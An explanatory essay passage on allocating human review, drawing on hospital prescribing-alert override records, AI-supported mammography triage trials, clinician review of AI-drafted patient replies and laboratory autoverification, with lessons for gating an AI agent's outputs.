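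Allocating review by consequence would have a similar added benefit if people checked more carefully when more was at stake. The aircraft study also tested this, by placing the nearest airport either close by or far away. Shutting down the wrong engine is much more dangerous when the airport is far away, but the distance had no effect on which source students followed. They may have had no room to improve, because they already chose the more reliable source at both distances. The study did not measure how hard students searched for errors, since they had both readings in front of them.

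There is better evidence that accountability improves checking, but the results are mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, whether or not they had been made accountable. But careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, in which case an employer could not produce the same result by assigning responsibility. Goddard cites two studies in which imposing accountability did make people more vigilant.

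The pilots also remembered seeing instrument readings that confirmed the automation's message, though no such readings had appeared. If a hospital asks its reviewer to sign for every approved refund, the reviewer may therefore sincerely attest to checks that never took place. The hospital would learn more by requiring the reviewer to enter the amount from the original bill, which they can't do without looking at it.

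## Hospital records of alerts that clinicians override

For decades, prescribing software has interrupted doctors with a warning when an order looked dangerous, and hospital computers have logged each warning and the doctor's response. Nobody planted errors in these cases, so researchers can rarely tell from the logs alone whether a doctor was right.

### How a prescribing alert arises

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, a rule engine compares the order with the patient's record and a database of known dangers. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where the pharmacy department built a database of drug pairs that the package inserts warn against combining. The software checks each new order against the patient's other active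 prescriptions, including those from other doctors, and opens a warning window when it finds a listed pair.

Allergy alerts work similarly. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes basic systems, which alert when the ordered drug or a related one is on the patient's allergy list, from complex ones, which also check whether the patient has since tolerated the drug.

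The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it, often after picking a reason from a list. This happens on a screen, so the hospital gets a record at almost no extra cost.

Records of overridden alerts are easy to misread. The Hokkaido system logged 1,449 alerts in a year, but Nasuhara and colleagues counted only 170 after merging repeats for the same patient, doctor and drug pair. Some doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning, accidentally cancelled the order, and entered it again. In a simple count, each of those mistakes would have counted as an accepted alert.

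Many hospitals also grade their alerts by severity. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes three levels in a system used by practices around Boston. A Level 1 alert warns of a life-threatening drug interaction, and the doctor must drop the interacting drug to proceed. A Level 2 alert warns of an interaction likely to cause serious injury, and the doctor can override it by giving a reason. A Level 3 alert appears on the screen without interrupting the doctor. This grading is the closest thing in hospital records to a consequence gate, because the size of the possible harm determines how firmly the software intervenes.

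### Why doctors override most alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that the researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

A high override rate does not by itself prove that doctors are tired of alerts, because when few alerts are relevant, careful doctors override almost as many as careless ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 93% of them, compared with 100% for a doctor who dismissed them all unread. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts is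 probably higher.

Some irrelevant alerts come from faults in the rules. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022) found in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* that software at a hospital in Jeddah treated the salt water in which nurses dilute some antibiotics as part of the drug that caused an allergy. More often, the rule is sound but does not fit the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), assessors rated most alerts as correct in content but many as irrelevant to the patient's situation.

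Judging whether an override was appropriate is also less objective than it looks. Reviewers within each study that Poly and colleagues examined agreed closely with one another, but results varied widely between studies. Reviewers judged none of the overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate in one intensive care study and 82% of them appropriate in another. The studies had different alerts and wrote their own criteria, and close agreement within a study shows only that its reviewers applied those criteria in the same way.

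Unlike most researchers, Slight and colleagues looked at what doctors did after overriding an alert. They studied 36 primary care practices from 2009 to 2011, in a system whose owners had already removed many needless alerts. Clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers took the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, picked eight overrides from each at random, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Many of the other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous excess of serotonin. Because the sample contains only heavy overriders, it is weak evidence about the average clinician.

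Clinicians promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, and according to the charts they did so in 43. Across all types of promised action, they followed through on 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, so only 43% of the whole sample was both appropriate and followed by the promised action. A hospital that lets its reviewer pass a flagged refund by selecting "will check next month" should expect a similar gap, and would need to audit whether those checks take place.

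Few studies measure what happens to patients after an override. Poly and colleagues list five that did, all of which linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs. Légat and colleagues found only one study that specifically reported outcomes for allergy alerts, and in that study overrides seldom led to harm.

### Alert load and repeated alerts

Légat and colleagues report that clinicians at two large academic medical centres overrode a growing share of allergy alerts, from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The share they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

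Growing fatigue could explain the rise in overrides, but so could worsening allergy lists, because even an attentive doctor will override more alerts if more of them are false. Hospitals often record ordinary side effects as allergies and seldom correct the lists. In one small study that Légat and colleagues describe, 55 patients who had tested negative for penicillin allergy returned to the same medical centre within a year, and staff had recorded the allergy again for 20 of them without good reason.

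Ancker and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing clinicians who received many alerts with those who received few, using records from 2010 to 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians. Most of the alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept each reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. Acceptance did not vary with a clinician's number of patients or visits, which suggests that the number of interruptions within a task matters more than how many patients the clinician sees in a day.

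The results for drug alerts are much less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall. Overload alone also doesn't easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders. These clinicians may have had sicker patients for whom the reminders were more useful, but the same kind of hidden difference could also explain the 30% figure.

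Ancker and colleagues found little sign that alerts lose their effect merely because clinicians have seen them before. Of the six new reminders they followed, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The evidence is mixed, however. In an earlier experiment they cite, alerts prompted doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

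Clinicians overrode a narrowly targeted alert less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings about common painkillers for patients with a gene variant that affects how they break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% of the alerts in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. They accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had not taken such a drug before and 40% for patients who had.

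*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) analyzed 233,537 alerts in three US states. The odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. Much of what looks like alert fatigue may therefore be clinicians choosing not to reconsider a decision they have already made. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

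The easiest lesson for the outpatient office to apply is to keep track of what the reviewer has already decided. If the reviewer approved a monthly refund to an insurer in March and the agent proposes the same refund in April, the software can show the earlier approval or skip the review. The risk is that circumstances have changed since the approval, just as a patient's kidneys can weaken after the first prescription.

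### Sorting alerts by severity

If doctors override alerts because too many are trivial, a hospital could interrupt them only for the dangerous ones. *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (Shah, Seger and colleagues, 2006) reports a test of this approach in 31 Boston-area practices. Over six months, the software produced 18,115 drug alerts. It displayed 71% of them without interrupting anyone and interrupted clinicians only for the 5,182 alerts of critical or high severity. Clinicians accepted 67% of those, far more than earlier studies of other systems had reported.

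Poly and colleagues list this study's override rate as 71%, but that is the share of alerts that did not interrupt clinicians. Clinicians overrode 33% of the interruptive alerts, which is below the range in the review.

Shah and colleagues had no comparison group with ungraded alerts, and the high acceptance may be partly due to the kinds of alert in their system. Poly and colleagues' review breaks down the results by kind: clinicians overrode 23% of drug-class alerts, 58% of alerts about interactions between two drugs and 90% of those about pregnancy. Drug-class alerts must have made up more than half the total for the overall override rate to be 33%. Clinicians accepted about 42% of the drug-interaction alerts, which is still high compared with the other records.

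Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently depending on severity, and the other displayed them all alike. Over a year, doctors accepted 29% of 31,876 alerts at the first centre and 10% of 39,474 at the second.

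Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with graded alerts, compared with 34% at the hospital without them, but the software at the first hospital did not let doctors override those alerts. The moderately severe alerts are a better test because doctors could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these where alerts were graded and 10% where they were not. That difference might come from the grading, fewer interruptions, clearer screens, or differences in the hospitals' doctors and their habits. The acceptance rates also do not show whether doctors were right to accept the alerts.

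A severity label is of little use if most alerts receive it. In the three-state records from 2006, the software rated 61.6% of interaction alerts as high-severity. Clinicians accepted 10.4% of those, 7.3% of moderate ones and 7.1% of low ones. Within the high-severity group, acceptance ranged from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the drugs involved, so clinicians were making much finer distinctions than the severity levels allowed.

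Even the top level can include many alerts that need no action. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2%. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced half of the alerts. In Jeddah, Naeem and colleagues studied only the highest of four levels and estimated that refining 14 rules and switching off four alerts would remove about 32% of the alerts at that level.

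The table compares acceptance of alerts by severity in the records that report this breakdown. For the Shanghai hospital in the last row, an alert counts as accepted if the doctor did not issue the flagged prescription.

| Records | Highest level accepted | Lower levels accepted | Could doctors override the highest level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 67% | No response required | Yes |
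| Paterno and colleagues, graded alerts | 100% | 29% (moderate) | No |
| Paterno and colleagues, ungraded alerts | 34% | 10% (moderate) | Yes |
| *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* | 10.4% | 7.3% (moderate), 7.1% (low) | Yes |
| Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* | 96.9% | 54.2% (warning), 1.0% (reminder) | Not by design |

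Tang and colleagues studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. Much of the steep gradient across alert levels in their figures follows from the hospital's rules, so it supports grading alerts less strongly than it appears to. Doctors could ignore a reminder, had to revise the prescription or write a reason after a warning, and could not issue the prescription at the mandatory level. The levels also contained different kinds of error. The hospital had put doubtful diagnoses mostly among the reminders and wrong doses, which are easier to correct, mostly among the warnings.

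Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing less severe drug interaction alerts in January 2014, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019). Among orders that triggered a single alert, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 in the five months before the change to 4,461 in the five months after. The share of these alerts that clinicians accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

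Doctors may not have changed their behaviour at all. The software had not recorded which of the earlier alerts were severe, and the figures would be the same if doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. Seeing fewer alerts also did not make them more attentive to other warnings, since acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The hospital did spare its staff nearly 15,000 interruptions, while losing at most about 220 alerts that doctors would have accepted. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of those 220 orders would have hurt someone.

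The best evidence for filtering by severity comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024. Each unit switched at a randomly chosen time to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The trial measured which combinations patients received rather than how doctors responded to the alerts. Among 9,887 patients, the rate of high-risk combinations was 12% lower with the new alerts after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

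Five of the units already had interaction alerts and the others did not, so the result combines the benefits of removing poor warnings and introducing good ones. It also reflects exposure to risk, not injuries. But the random timing makes it much harder to attribute the improvement to differences between hospitals, whereas such differences are the main weakness of the comparison by Paterno and colleagues.

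Findings on computerized alerts vary with study design. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 50 of 56 studies that compared periods before and after a change or followed trends over time, but in only 8 of 13 randomised trials. Only three of those trials reported effects on patients.

### Making an alert harder to override

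To override an alert at Hokkaido, a doctor had to phone a pharmacist for that day's password and enter it with a reason. This procedure applied only to drug pairs that the package inserts warned against, so it covered just a few serious cases, 170 in a year with more than 268,000 prescriptions.

Doctors still overrode 111 of the 170 alerts (65.3%) and dropped the other 59 orders (34.7%). Nasuhara and colleagues had no comparison group, but the share of orders dropped is almost the same as in Paterno and colleagues' study, where doctors at the hospital that did not grade its alerts accepted 34% of the most severe ones. The comparison is loose because the countries, drugs and ways of counting differed, but it gives no sign that the telephone call changed many doctors' decisions.

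Up to 28 months of medical records contained no recorded harm from the overridden combinations. With only 111 cases, though, the true rate of harm could be nearly 3%. The reasons doctors were required to give for overriding alerts were of little use, because almost every doctor chose "other".

The Shanghai hospital also added a second person, a pharmacist. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription after a warning, the software sent it to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through automatically. If the pharmacist objected, the doctor could reject the objection and issue the prescription anyway. Although the system provided for pharmacist review, pharmacists received only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged prescriptions, about 1%, and ran out of time on about a fifth of those.

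Releasing a prescription after 30 seconds avoids delay but lets errors through. Brian Strom and colleagues tested holding the prescription instead, in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, published in 2010. The trial covered one pair of drugs, the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together raise the risk of bleeding. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system.

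The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two groups. In one, what they called a "nearly hard stop" blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. In the other, clinicians got the hospitals' usual intervention by a pharmacist. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it.

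The university's ethics board first rejected the trial because the block seemed so obviously better that withholding it from half the clinicians would be wrong. After six months the board ended the trial early because the block had delayed drugs that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for two. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine.

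Compared with the usual intervention, the block produced about 85 extra desired responses in 194 alerts, or about 21 for each delay the researchers found. The block is worthwhile only if avoiding 21 of these combinations prevents more harm than one delay causes. The main measure cannot be used to determine this, because a clinician who gives up on a needed drug is counted as a success. Four delays are also too few to estimate the rate of delay precisely.

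The trial suggests that strict control can be unsafe even when it covers only the gravest cases. The alert concerned a real and serious interaction, but some patients needed both drugs. Stopping a correct action can cause great harm in high-stakes work too, and the value formula leaves out this harm. If urgent actions require approval, they need a reviewer who can answer quickly and a way for staff to proceed without approval in an emergency.

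### From interrupted doctors to reviewed machines

Hospital override rates cannot be used to estimate how many bad outputs a reviewer would miss, and the true figure could be higher or lower. An alert interrupts a decision that a person has made. The doctor who orders warfarin usually knows more about the patient than the software does, and so often has good reason to dismiss its warning. At a review gate, a person judges a decision that a machine has made. The reviewer who opens one of the agent's emails did none of the work behind it and may know less about the patient than the agent could find in the record.

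Still, doctors and reviewers both face a stream of flagged items, most of which need no action, and can let each one proceed with a click. Repeats will probably waste a reviewer's time as they waste a doctor's, and a "high-risk" label will probably lose its value if most of the queue carries it. The size of these effects would need to be measured separately for reviewers, because their job is to read the queue, while a doctor in the middle of a consultation wants to get past the alert.

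Alert categories also don't exactly match either kind of gate. Both hospitals sorted alerts by consequence to some extent, and the one with graded alerts did so more finely. The other hospital's checking software interrupted the doctor in the same way for every warning, somewhat like a component-type gate, but it warned only about listed dangers. None of these studies compared sorting by source with sorting by consequence.

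Severity levels are also an incomplete measure of consequence. The experts consulted for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (2013) noted that database companies rate interactions for a generic situation because they lack information about the individual patient. Such a rating estimates how serious the harm could be but includes little about how likely it is for this patient or whether doctors could reverse it. The category of alert provides some of the missing information. In the three-state records, clinicians accepted 23.0% of allergy alerts and 9.2% of interaction alerts. A hospital that combined severity with how often each category of alert had been right would have something close to a combined gate.

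Override records also contain only the cases in which the software raised an alert. An ordering system in Shanghai filled in a dose of two for a common nasal spray, meaning two sprays in each nostril. That is the right dose for adults but double the right dose for young children. The checking software treated the two as the total for both nostrils, which is right for young children, so it usually raised no alert. It flagged two to four of these prescriptions a month before pharmacists found the mismatch and corrected the rule in April 2024, and 3,022 that May.

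Between March and May, the number of alerts at the hospital rose by a quarter, and the share of flagged prescriptions that doctors withheld rose from 22% to 40%. Over the year, doctors withheld 85% of the flagged nasal spray prescriptions. The additional alerts did not make doctors less responsive, probably because most of them pointed to a clear mistake that took seconds to fix.

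## Clinical trials that send only some cases to people

Hospital alert records show how doctors respond to the warnings they receive. In a few studies, researchers instead varied how much human attention each case received and counted what people missed. The largest is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening.

### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* suggested that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a screening service needs roughly 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

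The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a screening service could reserve the second reading for the women most likely to have cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading.

In the AI group, commercial software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software's makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial only 3,800 women (7.2%) scored 10. About 1% scored high enough that radiologists were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

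Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without help and then switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two colleagues. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results.

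*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload, the cancers detected and the false positives (healthy women recalled for tests). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers (those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening).

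| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

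The radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, and screening detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

The main outcome was interval cancers, because a service can raise its detection count by finding tumours that would never have caused harm. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. An increase of more than 20% is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish a reduction.

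The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between rounds. The next round might have found many of the other extra cancers anyway, though finding them early could still spare a woman harsher treatment. Some may never have harmed anyone, but Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer.

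Moving second readings from low-risk to high-risk women probably does not explain the additional cancers, because high-risk women in the control group also had two readers. The new rule by itself mainly saved work. The marks on the images and the radiologists' knowledge of the score are more likely causes. The trial tested triage and these aids together, and only with one company's software, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre.

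Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with roughly the top 1% of AI scores, so they were not simply following the AI. This is reassuring, since wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists in laboratory experiments, but it does not show how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a cancer.

### What a risk score measures

Transpara's score ranks examinations by the probability that a woman has cancer. In the value formula, the score is an estimate of *p*, the probability that it would be wrong to send the woman home without further tests. The same software scores every examination but gives each case its own *p*, so a gate based on the score is not a component-type gate, which would assign one average *p* to everything the system produces. It is not a consequence gate either, because the score does not estimate the harm from missing a particular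 tumour.

Ignoring the stakes does little harm here because the probability of cancer varies widely. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the share in the trial was 88%, about one in 13 women with that score had a cancer that screening detected, compared with one in 1,200 of the rest. Other things being equal, a second reading in the low-scoring group would be worth as much only if a missed cancer there did more than 90 times as much harm. A score like this would be a poor guide in the imaginary office, where losses vary far more than error rates.

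Hernström and colleagues also used the score to influence how radiologists read examinations. Laboratory experiments had found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The researchers wanted radiologists to know whether cancer was likely, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The drawback is that if an examination showing cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist doesn't expect to find anything.

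Such cancers could be of a particular type. Screening detected 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can look subtle on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study did not suggest that the software gives these tumours low scores. But a service that relies on a risk score needs to check for this, because total detection can rise while one type of cancer receives less attention.

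### When nobody reads the low-risk cases

In MASAI, at least one person read every woman's mammogram. In a Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), no one read the examinations that the software classed as low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

The researchers applied this strategy and ordinary double reading in parallel to the same 31,301 women, so differences between two groups of women could not affect the comparison. Radiologists still read the low-risk examinations under the ordinary procedure and could therefore find cancers that the software missed.

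The AI strategy reduced radiologists' work by 63.6%. It raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and the recall rate by 14.8% in relative terms. The trial did not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to that of the ordinary strategy. Both increases came from conventional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same, and radiologists' work fell by a similar amount.

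The software cut the reading by almost two thirds without reducing the number of cancers found, but more women had to return for tests. A service that counts only radiologists' hours would miss the additional return visits.

Software can replace a reader safely only if it does not miss the same cases as the readers who remain. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give a worked example in which a clinician errs on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and a model on 7.5%. Both are wrong on 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% that would occur if their errors were independent, so the second check is weaker than one would expect from their separate error rates. This can happen in mammography, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

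Amoei and colleagues propose that every site measure this overlap before it adopts a model, and stop if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. But with the error rates in their example, even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases.

### Replies that a clinician must always approve

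Many US health systems now use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and they require a clinician to review every draft because a model wrote it. The clinician opens the message and chooses whether to edit the draft or write a new reply. Nothing goes out until the clinician sends it, whether the patient asked about parking or chest pain. Timothy Burdick, a physician who worked on a Dartmouth study of such drafts, said in the Today's Hospitalist article *Writing patient messages with AI* that physician oversight will always be necessary, however good the drafts become.

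The drafts do contain errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician examined 100 drafts from Stanford's live system and found at least one error in 57. The sample deliberately included many drafts that software had already flagged, so the usual rate is probably lower. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one of them, a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

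In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies containing planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They were about as bad at spotting missing information as at spotting false statements.

The physicians may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for these replies. Still, their catch rate is far below the 80% assumed for the imaginary hospital. At 30%, reviewing one of the agent's $300 emails would be worth 70 cents instead of about $5. Requiring a clinician to approve every draft makes someone responsible for each reply, but like the FDA's criterion for decision support software, it relies on clinicians to use their ability to check.

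The rule also takes up clinicians' time on every message. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians generally used no more than about 20% of the drafts, and in one pilot they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. There was no significant reduction in reply time in any of the pilots, and in one, clinicians spent longer reading once they received drafts. Some clinicians still reported a lighter mental load.

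Use was much higher in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a hospital where staff do not work in English. Clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept a substantial part of it wrote faster but took longer to read before acting, so their total inbox time hardly changed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes much of the editing burden to errors and unnecessary details in the drafts.

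A consequence gate could let the software answer routine administrative questions and keep clinicians' time for medical ones. This has some support from a small simulation, in which specialists judged all of GPT-4's answers to 20 simple administrative questions appropriate and complete, compared with 75% of its answers to 20 complex medical questions. But a system that fails on none of 20 questions could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, so the result is too uncertain to justify sending replies without anyone checking them.

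Software could also choose which drafts need a closer look. Chen and colleagues built a checker that does this by comparing each draft with clinicians' past replies to similar messages. It flagged 36 of the 100 drafts that the physician examined, so it passed at least 21 of the 57 in which the physician found an error.

Such checkers are particularly weak at detecting missing information. Fox and colleagues tested AI models that check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. Each model scored a correct note and a flawed copy, and succeeded if it gave the flawed copy the lower score. Random guessing would succeed half the time. The models succeeded on 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but on only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

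The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the best method still detected only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Clinicians who reviewed only the flagged notes would miss most of these omissions.

### Laboratory results that nobody reads

Hospital laboratories have long released many results without human review. An analyser measures, say, the potassium in a blood sample, and software compares the result with a set of rules. If the result breaks none of them, the software sends it straight to the doctor who ordered the test. Otherwise, laboratory staff look at it first. This practice is called autoverification.

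*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes the original system at Zhongshan Hospital in China, designed in 2012 for 60 measurements. The software released a report only if the report broke none of 359 rules.

| Type of rule | Number of rules | When a person sees the result | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument range | 120 | The value is outside the range that the analyser can measure | Novelty |
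| Instrument alarm | 107 | The analyser has signalled a problem | Probability of error |
| Limit check | 60 | The value is outside limits set for that test | Novelty, and partly stakes |
| Delta check | 60 | The value differs too much from the patient's last result | Novelty for this patient |
| Critical value | 8 | The level could mean immediate danger | Stakes |
| Logic | 4 | Two or more results contradict each other | Probability of error |

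Critical values relate most directly to the stakes. The eight rules covered calcium, sodium, potassium and glucose, where an extreme level can be life-threatening. A patient with a correct critical result needs help quickly, but an incorrect result may lead a doctor to treat a healthy person for an emergency.

A value outside the analyser's range is novel in the strict sense, because nobody has established how accurate the analyser is there. A large change from the patient's last result is novel in a looser sense. The analyser may have measured thousands of similar values, but this one is unusual for this patient. The patient may have become much sicker or started treatment, or the tube may contain another patient's blood. The software cannot distinguish these causes, so it sends the result to a person.

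*Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* shows how a laboratory can set the threshold for such a change. HbA1c measures a patient's average blood sugar over recent months. The laboratory calculated from the test's imprecision and patients' ordinary variation that a change of more than 8.5% between two results would rarely be due to chance. If a patient's last value was 7.0, the software held a new result for review if it was below about 6.4 or above about 7.6.

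With this rule, 98.8% of results passed the delta check, compared with 95.4% under a fixed limit of 0.5. The fixed limit would have left staff with almost four times as many delta check failures to review. It is too strict for patients with high values, whose results normally vary by larger amounts.

Logical rules produced most of the remaining work in that laboratory. In one version of the system, they held 14.15% of results, compared with 1.09% for the delta check, 0.87% for the reporting limits and 0.33% for the instrument's own flags. A few rules can account for most of the queue, so the number of rules is a poor guide to workload.

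How much work automatic release saves also depends on whether it is measured by test or by sample. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* covers 83,699 blood samples from the second half of 2017. Each of four clotting tests passed between 91% and 96% of the time, but only about 79% of samples passed all four. The gap was far wider in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, where the software released 71.1% of individual tests but only 21% of tubes needed no human review.

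The hospital in the example could have the same problem. If an email from the agent contains five statements and the gate holds the whole email when any one looks unusual, a rule that flags only a minority of statements could still send most emails to the reviewer.

There is much less evidence about errors than about workload. These evaluations mostly report how many results pass and how much time the laboratory saves, and a measured rate of wrongly released results is hard to find. To measure that rate, a laboratory would have to repeat or re-examine a random sample of the results that passed.

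This kind of gate also misses some errors. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* lists misidentifying the patient among the common errors that occur before analysis. If staff swap the tubes of two patients with similar, normal results, neither result breaks a rule and the software releases both. The swap may do little harm, but missing it could hide the fact that staff often mix up tubes.

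Laboratories can rely on these rules partly because an analyser produces a number, which can be checked against known limits and the result from the patient's last visit. A drafted reply to a patient has no such limits, so a wrong dose recommended in fluent prose won't trigger an alarm like the analyser's unless someone builds one.

### Trials that compare routing rules

Amoei and colleagues suggest alarms of this kind for language models in medicine. People would check a case when the model's answers change from one run to the next, when it cites sources that do not support its answer, or when it accepts an unsafe assumption in the question. They would also check rare, atypical or urgent cases, regardless of the model's answer. This is a combined gate because it uses both the ways this type of system fails and the novelty and stakes of the case. The proposal is conceptual, and Amoei and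 colleagues call a prospective comparison with uniform or accuracy-triggered review "the natural next study".

No known trial from 2025 or 2026 directly compares a component-type gate with a consequence gate. MASAI and the Spanish trial compared triage by risk with reading everything twice. The studies of AI-drafted replies compared having drafts with not having them and always required a clinician's approval, so they provide no evidence on what would happen if clinicians read only the riskier replies.

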